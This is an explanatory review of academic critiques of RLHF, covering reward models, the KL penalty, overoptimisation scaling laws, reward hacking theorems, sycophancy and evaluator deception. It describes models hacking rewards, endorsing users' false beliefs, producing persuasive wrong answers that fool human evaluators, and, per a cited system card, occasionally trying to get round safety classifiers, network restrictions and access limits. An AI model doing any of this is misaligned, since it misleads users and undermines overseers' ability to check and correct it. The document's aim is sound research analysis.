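# Academic critiques of RLHF as a safety method and as a commercial tool

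## What RLHF does and the two standards by which it is judged

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a rule that gives a program a numerical reward for each attempt, and the program shifts towards whatever received higher rewards. In RLHF, the rule comes from people's choices between outputs. This suits goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as holding a helpful conversation. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the method in its present form in 2017, and by 2023 it was part of the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

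Developers wanted RLHF to make chatbots good enough to release and to make them safe. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it "an important technical and storytelling tool" for deploying AI systems. Academic critics mostly accept that RLHF made chatbots good enough to release, but they deny that this shows the chatbots are safe. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) set out the reasons at length in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

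### From two answers to a trained chatbot

Before RLHF starts, the developer has a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. If a user asks it whether cooked rice is safe to eat after a night on the kitchen counter, it will produce a plausible continuation, which might be an answer or more questions about rice.

First, the model generates two responses to the question. One advises throwing the rice away because bacteria in it can leave a toxin that survives reheating. The other advises reheating the rice until it steams. A rater reads both and picks one, and the developer collects many such comparisons from many raters on many prompts.

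Next the developer fits a reward model to the choices. This is a second model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, its prediction of how well people would rate that response. Choices are not numbers, so something has to connect the two, and the usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′))

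Here y and y′ are two responses to the same prompt, r(y) and r(y′) are their scores, and P is the probability that a rater picks y. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z to a value between 0 and 1. If the advice to discard the rice scores 2 and the advice to reheat it scores 1, the gap is 1 and the predicted probability is about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the standard fitting procedure as minimising the negative log-likelihood. This means the developer adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

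The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction, so no particular score means that a response is acceptable. If both answers about the rice had been dangerous, the rater would still have picked one, and the reward model would have learned to score it higher.

In the last step the developer trains the chatbot itself, which at this stage goes by the name of the policy: a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Training looks for the policy that maximises

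E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The policy is π and the base model is π₀. E[r(y)] is the expected reward, the average score of π's responses to the training prompts. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. For a prompt x, it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over responses drawn from π, where π(y|x) is the probability of response y given x. If a policy dropped responses that made up half of the base model's probability and doubled the probability of the rest, the divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69. The positive number β is the penalty per unit of divergence.

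The penalty exists because the reward model is reliable only for text resembling what the raters saw. Casper and colleagues report that without the penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well. They add that the reward model tends to be inaccurate on the very outputs that training pushes the policy toward. In practice, developers repeat the whole cycle, collecting fresh comparisons as the policy changes.

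Casper and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF has advantages. It lets people convey a goal without writing a reward function. The resulting reward can be harder to exploit than a hand-written one, and it can provide intermediate guidance that a designer would otherwise have to engineer. Judging is also easier than demonstrating, since a rater who could not write a good paragraph on food safety may well recognise one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of how hand-written rewards fail, including agents that accumulated intermediate points without reaching the goal and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Learning from demonstrations is limited too, because a system that copies an expert struggles to surpass the expert. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge the dispute over whether RLHF solves alignment,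 the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, but still regard RLHF as an important early step.

### The framing of the 2023 survey

Casper and colleagues released their survey of more than 250 papers in July 2023, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it the same year. Of its 32 authors, 29 listed a university affiliation, and none listed a company that sells chatbots. Most of the survey describes problems, which the authors divide into those that better practice could address and those that no form of RLHF can fully solve.

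The authors want the catalogue to make researchers and policymakers look closely at how RLHF's role as an "alignment strategy" relates to its role as an "engineering tool". They define neither phrase, so readers have to infer the difference from the rest of the paper. An engineering tool is useful if it improves whatever the engineer measures, whereas an alignment strategy has to give grounds for believing that a system will behave as people want, including in conditions that nobody has measured. RLHF could be an excellent engineering tool but an inadequate alignment strategy, in which case evidence that it works as a tool would be weak evidence that it works as a strategy.

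Let q(x, y) be the true quality of response y to prompt x. A company releasing a product needs q to be high on average over the prompts that customers ordinarily send. Bad answers hurt the company roughly in proportion to how often they occur.

A safety claim has to cover failures that hardly change this average. Some are rare. A model that gives a seriously harmful answer once in a million responses loses almost nothing on average, but at ten million responses a day it gives ten such answers. Other failures happen because someone provokes them. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get around the model's restrictions; in a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will process. Because attackers choose x themselves, safety against them depends on the worst q they can find with the time and skill they have, however rarely ordinary customers would send that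 prompt.

Evaluators also miss some failures because they observe only somebody's estimate of q. If most raters wrongly believe that steaming-hot rice is safe, they prefer answers that say so, the reward model scores those answers highly, and similar raters count them as successes in a later evaluation.

### Average and worst case

RLHF's training objective, like the product standard, is an average. E[r(y)] averages predicted ratings over the prompts the developer put into the training set, so a prompt that makes up a millionth of that set carries a millionth of the weight. Developers can give hostile prompts more weight by adding more of them, as Casper and colleagues urge, but they can only add attacks that some person or program has already found.

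With the penalty, the policy that maximises the objective for a fixed reward model gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(y)/β). Casper and colleagues describe this in Bayesian terms, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. With β at 1, a response that scores five points below another becomes about 148 times less likely relative to it than it was in the base model. Anything the base model could have produced still remains possible under the ideal policy, and a cleverly worded prompt may make it probable again. Real training only approximates this policy and may suppress a given response more or less than the formula implies, so the formula gives reason to suspect, but does not prove, that suppressed responses can be recovered.

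Casper and colleagues conclude that RLHF seems to improve a system's average performance, but that its effect on worst-case behaviour is unclear. They note that RLHF was not designed to withstand attack, and they cite the many jailbreaks and prompt injections that had worked on RLHF-trained models by mid-2023. Those attacks prove that worst-case behaviour was still bad after training, but not that RLHF made it worse or failed to improve it, since a base model has few restrictions to get round in the first place. Their caution seems right, because settling the question would require comparing the same model under attack before and after RLHF.

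The gap between average and worst-case performance also appears in systems trained without human feedback. Casper and colleagues point to game-playing systems, including Go programs, that perform at a very high level but fail badly against opponents built to exploit them. A Go program's reward is exact because the rules determine who has won. Casper and colleagues therefore class vulnerability to attack as a tractable problem, one that better training could address, though they call the classification marginal and concede that no one had yet managed to guarantee robustness against realistic attacks.

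Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released that July, reports both kinds of evidence. Anthropic calls the model its most aligned to date on an automated audit of behaviour. When it monitored the model's use inside the company, it also found that the model occasionally tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and by Anthropic's account the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal. A customer survey would not detect such a low rate, but it could still mean nearly a hundred incidents in a million completions, counting only those that the monitoring caught.

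### How training has changed since 2023

The three steps above describe the method that Casper and colleagues criticised. Laboratories have since added other sources of reward, and Anthropic's documents describe one of them. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long statement of the values and behaviour that the company wants, and said that it uses the document at various stages of training. Claude uses the constitution to produce training data for later versions, including rankings of possible responses. In the rice example, an AI model given a written statement of principles would replace the rater. According to Anthropic's July document, the company still uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

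Two other kinds of reward don't require a person to rate each answer. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result, and Lambert covers training with these rewards alongside RLHF. For open-ended questions, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as a weighted sum, in which a judge's score on each criterion is multiplied by that criterion's weight and the results are added. A rubric for the rice question might give five points for mentioning the heat-resistant toxin and one for brevity.

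How much of the critique still applies depends on which part of the training a developer has replaced. Tired, careless or unrepresentative raters matter less when raters do less of the work. Training a reward model and a policy together causes problems that Casper and colleagues consider rather particular to RLHF. These problems disappear when a program checks the answers instead of a learned reward model.

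Using feedback from AI models only partly removes the dependence on human judgment. Casper and colleagues observe that these models have themselves learned from human-generated data and that people still write their instructions. In three experiments they cite, humans disagreed with the AI feedback in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases. Someone also has to establish that the model giving the feedback is aligned, which is the original problem. Using a constitution gives its writers, rather than the raters, influence over the system's values, but it doesn't settle whose values the system should follow.

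A model can also still exploit the reward. A response could earn the five points for naming the toxin and still recommend eating the rice. The survey of rubric-guided training calls this reward hacking and treats it as overfitting to brittle rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes a remedy, and two of its training set-ups switch off the KL penalty entirely, so nothing in the objective keeps the policy near its starting point. Computer-checked rewards are harder to exploit, but software tests are also a stand-in for working software, and code can pass them and still be wrong.

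The worst-case objection applies to any method that raises a model's average score over a finite set of prompts when the model is then released to people who can type anything. The source of the reward makes little difference. Anthropic concedes much of this in its post on the constitution, where it tells readers to keep in mind the gap between intention and reality and acknowledges that methods that work on current models might fail on more capable ones.

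## The limits that Casper and colleagues call fundamental

Casper and colleagues list 23 problems with RLHF and classify 13 as tractable and ten as fundamental. They call a problem fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. Better practice can ease a fundamental problem, but developers have to compensate for what remains with other safety measures or avoid the problem by using something other than RLHF.

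Collecting human feedback gives rise to ten problems, four of them fundamental. The reward model has five, four of them fundamental, and the policy has six, two of them fundamental. The last two come from training the reward model and the policy together, and both are tractable. In an appendix the authors give a short reason for every label, and they call some labels marginal. Their reasons for the fundamental ones are:

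| Stage | Problem | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback | People cannot evaluate difficult tasks well | Human intelligence is limited |
| Feedback | People can be misled | Human fallibility cannot be fully overcome |
| Feedback | Cost trades off against quality | Diverse, high-quality examples take more effort |
| Feedback | Richness trades off against efficiency | Richer annotations take more effort |
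| Reward model | One person's values are hard to express as a reward function | Nobody can model context perfectly (marginal) |
| Reward model | One reward function cannot represent a diverse society | This is a limitation of AI alignment itself |
| Reward model | Reward models can generalise badly from correct labels | A finite sample cannot represent unlimited cases (marginal) |
| Reward model | Optimising an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | An imperfect reward always leaves hacking possible |
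| Policy | Policies can fail in deployment after correct rewards in training | Deployment always differs from training (marginal) |
| Policy | Optimal agents tend to seek power | Power is useful to agents |

### What a single score cannot hold

The four reward-model problems all involve reward misspecification, a mismatch between what the reward measures and what its designers want. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes three types of mismatch that Pan and colleagues proposed in 2022. A misweighted reward measures the right qualities but gives them the wrong relative importance, for instance by counting brevity more than accuracy in an answer about leftover rice. In an ontological error, the reward measures one thing in place of another, such as a confident tone instead of correctness. In a scope error, it measures the right thing over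 too narrow a range, as when raters score single replies but users hold long conversations.

Some misspecification comes from the comparisons themselves. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always value response type A at 1. They value type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its merit in the other 60% and value it at 0. A therefore wins 60% of comparisons, although raters value B at 4 on average (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0). The Bradley-Terry model converts a 60% win rate into a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, in A's favour. The gap would be the same if raters valued B at 1,000 instead of 10, because a comparison records which response won but not by how much.

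Training then widens the gap. If the base model produces A and B equally often and the KL penalty has a weight β of 0.1, the ideal policy will produce A about 58 times as often as B.

The example works only if the reward model cannot distinguish the good Bs from the bad ones using the text, because otherwise it could score them separately. Under the same condition, the arithmetic also applies to harms. Suppose one style of medical answer is slightly better than its rival in 95 comparisons out of 100 and dangerous in the other five. It wins 95% of the time and gets a score about 2.9 higher, however dangerous those five answers are. Asking raters for numerical ratings instead of choices would record the size of the difference, but Casper and colleagues report that people calibrate such ratings poorly and that different raters use them inconsistently.

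A reward function may also be the wrong form for one person's values. Someone might type the same question about rice twice, wanting a one-line answer while cooking and a careful one while looking after a sick parent. The reward model receives only the text. Preferences also change over time, and the standard models of how people choose make assumptions that are often wrong. Casper and colleagues cite several papers that dispute the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising a single numerical reward can capture any goal. They still call this case marginal because better modelling would help.

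The difficulty is worse with many people. In three studies that Casper and colleagues cite, raters agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time, where random choices would give 50%. Low agreement could mean that raters are careless or that they want different things, and the usual training method treats both as noise. Suppose the cautious answer about rice wins 60% of comparisons. Every rater may waver, or 60% of raters may always choose it while 40% always reject it. Either way, the reward model learns the same gap of 0.41, and with the same β the chatbot gives nearly everyone the cautious answer.

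Developers who record which rater made which choice can distinguish raters who are inconsistent from raters who disagree with one another, and researchers have built reward models that represent raters separately. This doesn't settle what one chatbot should do for people who want opposite things. Sometimes the majority has no consistent preference to follow, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. For example, three equal groups of raters might rank three answers differently. From best to worst, the first group ranks them brief, cautious, detailed; the second ranks them cautious, detailed, brief; and the third ranks them detailed, brief, cautious. Two-thirds prefer brief to cautious, two-thirds prefer cautious to detailed, and two-thirds prefer detailed to brief. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same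 score, just as it would if nobody had a preference.

Casper and colleagues point out that even if everyone agreed and every label was correct, many different reward models could still fit the data, in some cases even with unlimited data. If the better answer in every training pair is also the longer one, a reward model that counts words predicts the raters' choices as well as one that tracks accuracy. The two models' scores would diverge only on long, inaccurate answers, which the raters never saw and which a policy rewarded for length will start to produce. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* proposes training the policy against the whole set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true one. This should reduce the dependence on any single guess, but a developer has to assume how strong the correlation is, since nobody observes the true reward.

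### Why optimisation can help and then harm

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy is optimised further against an imperfect reward. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs, optimised policies against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

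They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that these formulas fitted the gold score R, counted from a starting value of zero:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

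Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b are positive and differ between the methods. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the proxy would think the model was still improving. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it held beyond that range when they tested it with n up to 60,000.

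Gao and colleagues offer two explanations, but only the second accounts for the fall in true quality. First, suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent random error, both normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for errors that happen to raise the score. If quality and error vary equally, true quality still rises, on average by half as much as the proxy score. For true quality to fall, the proxy has to become misleading on responses unlike those the raters saw. For example, longer answers might be better among those the raters saw, but beyond some length extra words make an answer worse while the proxy keeps rewarding them. They think this second effect is mainly responsible for the decline.

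In their experiments, larger proxies and more data both moved the peak and improved the gold score. Under simplifying assumptions, they also calculate that covering the same distance in k rounds, with fresh labels for each, adds b·d·log k to the final score. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. The study treats the gold model as the truth and leaves out the further gap between what raters choose and what people want, so it probably understates the problem for real RLHF.

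Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their mathematical model the true qualities of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, and the average gain over the base policy can be at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Whichever of the two quantities in the braces is smaller sets the ceiling. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the base model cannot raise the ceiling and risks overoptimisation. More data does raise it, but very slowly. With p at one half, doubling the ceiling that 1,000 comparisons allow would take about a trillion.

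To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label between 600 and 300,000 pairs, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, against 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the slow growth. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and used no human raters. Aouad and colleagues list policy training and human preferences as next steps. The ceiling applies to any way of using the comparisons, which suggests that part of the limit comes from how little information each comparison provides and would remain under a better training algorithm.

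### How fundamental the limits are

Casper and colleagues title one problem with the claim that optimising an imperfect reward "leads to reward hacking", but their appendix supports only the weaker claim that hacking "will always be a possibility". Later authors disagree about which claim is right. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat the divergence between a proxy and its target as something to measure in each case, because the target can improve, stagnate or get worse as the proxy score rises.

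Ulurmak and Kurban also say that it would count against a claim of overoptimisation if stronger optimisation improved both the learned reward and an independently measured target, across repeated runs and changes of conditions chosen in advance. The target must be measured independently because shared errors can make the two measurements agree if the same reward model or judge supplies both.

The mathematics favours the weaker claim. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, under fairly general conditions, that as optimisation of a proxy increases, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The theorem is called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows for cases where the true reward keeps rising. Where the true reward peaks, a developer could in principle stop there, but finding the peak requires a measure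 of true quality. Gao and colleagues had such a measure only because they had defined one.

Casper and colleagues also rely on a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues, who call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their two main theorems and corrects one of them. If the available policies include a continuous range, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank policies exactly as the true reward does and trivial ones that rate all policies equally. If the set of policies is finite, a useful unhackable proxy always exists under a mild condition. A language model's probabilities vary continuously, so the first theorem seems closer to practice. The second applies when a developer chooses among, say, five saved versions of a model, but it doesn't identify which proxy is unhackable.

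This definition is strict, since one badly ordered pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' looser definition, a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the policy training started from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that rewards corrected by its method are not hackable in this sense. The result concerns average quality and does not settle worst-case behaviour.

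Another objection is that most of the ten limits are not specific to RLHF. Any system that learns from a finite sample can fail on cases outside it. Good data costs more whatever the method, and power is useful to agents however they were trained. Direct alignment algorithms adjust the policy from comparisons without training a separate reward model, so they fall outside Casper and colleagues' definition of RLHF. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. Ulurmak and Kurban report a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and the related model R1-Zero in 13.9%. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used automatically checked rewards and no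 human preferences. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that their result covers one model family under one protocol.

Casper and colleagues concede much of this. They write that many of the problems are instances of broader ones in machine learning, and that whose values to encode is a question for alignment in general. Their test is only whether RLHF can fully solve a problem, and there may be no known method that can fully solve several of the ten. The limits most specific to RLHF are those of its human raters, who can be swayed by a confident tone in a way that a proof-checking program cannot.

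The objection that other methods share these faults is a good reply to anyone who wants to replace RLHF with one of those methods. It does not help someone who offers RLHF as evidence of safety, because RLHF still has the faults. Shared faults even make defence in depth, the remedy Casper and colleagues propose, harder to achieve, since safety measures with the same weaknesses tend to fail together.

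### A safety test with a statistical guarantee

If training cannot remove the errors, a developer might at least test for them and reject models that fail. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build such a test into the method. They fit two models to human preferences: a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. They train the policy to be helpful while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a threshold. Then they run the policy on prompts held back from training and accept it only if

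average cost + t · s/√m ≤ threshold

Here m is the number of test prompts, s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution that depends on the chosen confidence. If the policy fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The authors prove that, with the failure probability set at 10%, the algorithm will return an unsafe model at most 10% of the time if the average cost is normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples.

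"Unsafe" in this theorem means that the expected score from the learned cost model is above the threshold. The guarantee therefore covers the error from testing on a limited number of prompts, but not errors in the cost model. If the people who labelled harmful responses shared a mistaken belief, the cost model has probably learned it, and more test prompts will only make the developer more confident in a wrong score. The policy was also trained against the same cost model used to test it, so it may have learned to exploit that model's mistakes.

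Even the threshold is hard to interpret. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, trained the cost model with extra terms that raised the costs of harmful responses and lowered those of harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out and use the Bradley-Terry formula alone. That formula determines only the differences between scores, so a cost of zero doesn't correspond to any particular level of harm. Subtracting 10 from every cost would preserve those differences but let some failing policies pass.

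The test also checks only the average cost. A policy could give responses that cost −1 in 99 cases out of 100 and +50 in the other. Its average cost would be −0.49, and with 4,000 test prompts, the number the authors used, the margin for sampling error is only about 0.1. The policy would comfortably pass at a threshold of zero, even though about forty of its test responses would be very costly.

In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the method never returned a policy that the cost model rated unsafe. A method with a true failure rate of 10% would also return no unsafe policies in 30 trials about 4% of the time, so the result is consistent with the theorem but doesn't confirm it very precisely. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini provided more independent evidence by comparing the harmlessness of answers to 100 new prompts from two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. The version trained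 with the new method won 46 comparisons against the Safe RLHF version, tied 25 and lost 29, a modest improvement on small models. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee also requires prompts in deployment to follow the same distribution as those in training, and that users may rephrase requests to evade detection.

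## How training on human approval can give false assurance

Raters can only reward what they can see. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object by judging two-dimensional images of its attempts. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of reaching for it, and the raters could not tell this from a real grasp. Anyone who used the same images to inspect the trained hand would have approved it.

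Such an inspection gives false assurance: confidence that the evidence does not support, because the evidence would have looked good either way. The argument that RLHF can do the same for language models has four premises:

1. RLHF trains a model to win human approval.
2. People sometimes approve of outputs that are false or bad for them.
3. Optimisation makes those outputs more common wherever they score better than honest ones.
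4. Developers check the result with the same kind of approval, so the check misses what the training missed.

All four appear in the survey by Casper and colleagues, though not in one place. The first describes the method. A reward model learns what people approve of, which may differ from what benefits them. For the second, Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. The third is a case of the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Casper and colleagues add that RLHF rewards models for misleading people whenever it works.

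The fourth part of the argument comes from a remark about testing reward models. Developers cannot observe the true reward, so they usually train a policy on the reward model and ask people to rate the policy's outputs. Errors in training and evaluation will then be correlated. Casper and colleagues class this problem as tractable. They infer the danger of false assurance from these parts and do not measure how often it occurs.

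Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a set of prompts and raters notice 70 of them. If training removes only those 70, the model improves, but raters now find no errors even though 30 remain. If training instead replaces the 70 with errors that raters miss, raters also find none, but the model still makes 100. False assurance can therefore arise even when training improves a model, and because the ratings are identical in both cases, a developer needs some other measurement to tell them apart.

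### When optimisation favours agreement

Researchers have studied the second and third premises most closely through sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's view even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation increases it. They start from the ideal policy, which weights each of the base model's responses by e^(r/β). Let A be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. On a given prompt, the share of endorsing responses changes by

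Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)]

where the covariance and the average both run over the base model's own responses. The denominator is always positive, so the covariance decides the direction. Sycophancy rises if endorsing responses have larger weights on average than corrections, and falls if they have smaller ones.

Suppose a base model endorses the belief in 40% of its responses, endorsement scores 1, correction scores 0, and β equals 1. Endorsements then have a weight of about 2.72 and corrections a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6 × 1, or 1.69, and the covariance is 0.41. The share of endorsements therefore rises by 0.41/1.69, about 24 percentage points, to 64%. If the two scores are swapped, the share falls to about 20%. The optimisation is equally strong in both cases, so the difference comes from the reward.

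Shapira and colleagues point out that if a base model is confident enough to almost never endorse the belief, training has little endorsement to amplify. That protection depends on β. If the base model endorses the belief in 1% of responses and endorsement scores one point higher, the ideal policy endorses it in 2.7% of responses when β is 1, but in 99.6% when β is 0.1.

Comparing average scores can also mislead, because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of endorsements score 0 and the other 5% score 6, so endorsements average only 0.3. Weak optimisation, with β at 10, lowers the share of endorsements from 40% to 39%, but stronger optimisation, with β at 1, raises it to 84%. A developer who tested only the weakly optimised version would conclude that training reduces sycophancy.

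The bias in the reward comes from comparisons between a response that endorses a user's mistaken belief and one that corrects it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters exactly, the average gap in reward between the two equals the average log-odds that raters choose the endorsement. A few pairs in which raters overwhelmingly prefer the correction can therefore outweigh many in which they narrowly prefer the endorsement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may share the misconception. A company that trains on its own users' ratings is in this position, as OpenAI was when GPT-4o became conspicuously sycophantic in 2025.

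To test how often reward models favour agreement, researchers took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or an objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Because the model was instructed to agree or to correct, its responses may differ from what a model would write without those instructions.

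They then tested the prediction with best-of-n sampling. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement received a higher reward and fell on the others. The successful prediction is more convincing because they had measured those rewards on a different model's responses. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the original. The third premise therefore holds for a large minority of prompts where the user is mistaken, but on most of them the same optimisation pushes the model to correct the user.

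Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every response that endorses a false belief:

max{0, β · log(m₁/m₀)}

Here m₁ is the average weight of endorsing responses and m₀ is the average weight of corrections. In the 40% example, the penalty is exactly 1 point, which cancels the advantage of endorsement and brings the share of endorsing responses back to 40%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the policy trained with this penalty is the closest to what RLHF would otherwise have produced, among all policies no more sycophantic than the base model. They leave testing to future work, but cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

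The penalty does not address the 40% that was there before training. It also requires a detector that can recognise agreement, even when expressed through tone or selective framing, and someone who knows that the user is wrong. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, the policy can learn to exploit them, so the penalty adds a second imperfect proxy to the first.

### Whether people can check the result

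*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the fourth premise by asking people to judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF. In one task, the model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. Both tasks have known correct answers, so Wen and colleagues could check whether the outputs people approved were correct.

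The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models. One was specific to the task and had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments. The other was general and had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they simulated one by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. Thirty-five experienced readers evaluated the answers, with three minutes per question and access to the passage. Ten students with programming experience evaluated the programs, with ten minutes for each.

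| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Judgements in error, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, simulated | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The middle column covers only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the two are compared on the same questions. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance on these. They did not put in less effort, since readers used their full three minutes on both versions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. Its faulty programs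 were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

These figures help show how strongly approval indicates that an answer is correct. Suppose half of all answers are correct and evaluators approve 70% of the correct ones, a figure chosen for illustration. If they also approve 41.0% of the wrong ones, an approved answer has a 63% chance of being correct. If they approve 65.1% of the wrong ones, the chance is 52%, barely above the 50% chance before evaluation.

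The models had only 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time or expertise might have done better. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found a more serious problem, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models for question answering never received the passage, so their scores could reflect how plausible an argument sounded but not whether it was true. During training, the model that wrote the answers usually received only the start of the passage, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to settle the question. When they reran the original set-up, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

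They then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. When they kept the new model but removed the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. It did not fall as it had in their reproduction with the old set-up, so the missing text explains why the model failed to learn but may not be the only reason accuracy fell in that earlier test.

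Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the task-specific version that produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, although that version's reward model had the same flaw. The programming result is less open to this criticism because most problem descriptions were complete. Length limits cut off roughly a third of them, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

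Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately limited the information because real raters cannot check long sources either. Many raters do judge claims without consulting a source, but the paper does not mention the restriction and presents the set-up as standard practice. A developer who wanted correct answers would also be unlikely to hide the passage from the model that had to answer. The experiment is still evidence that training can make wrong answers more persuasive when the reward cannot detect errors, even to people who have the source in front of them. It is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF does this, and the effect there would probably differ in size.

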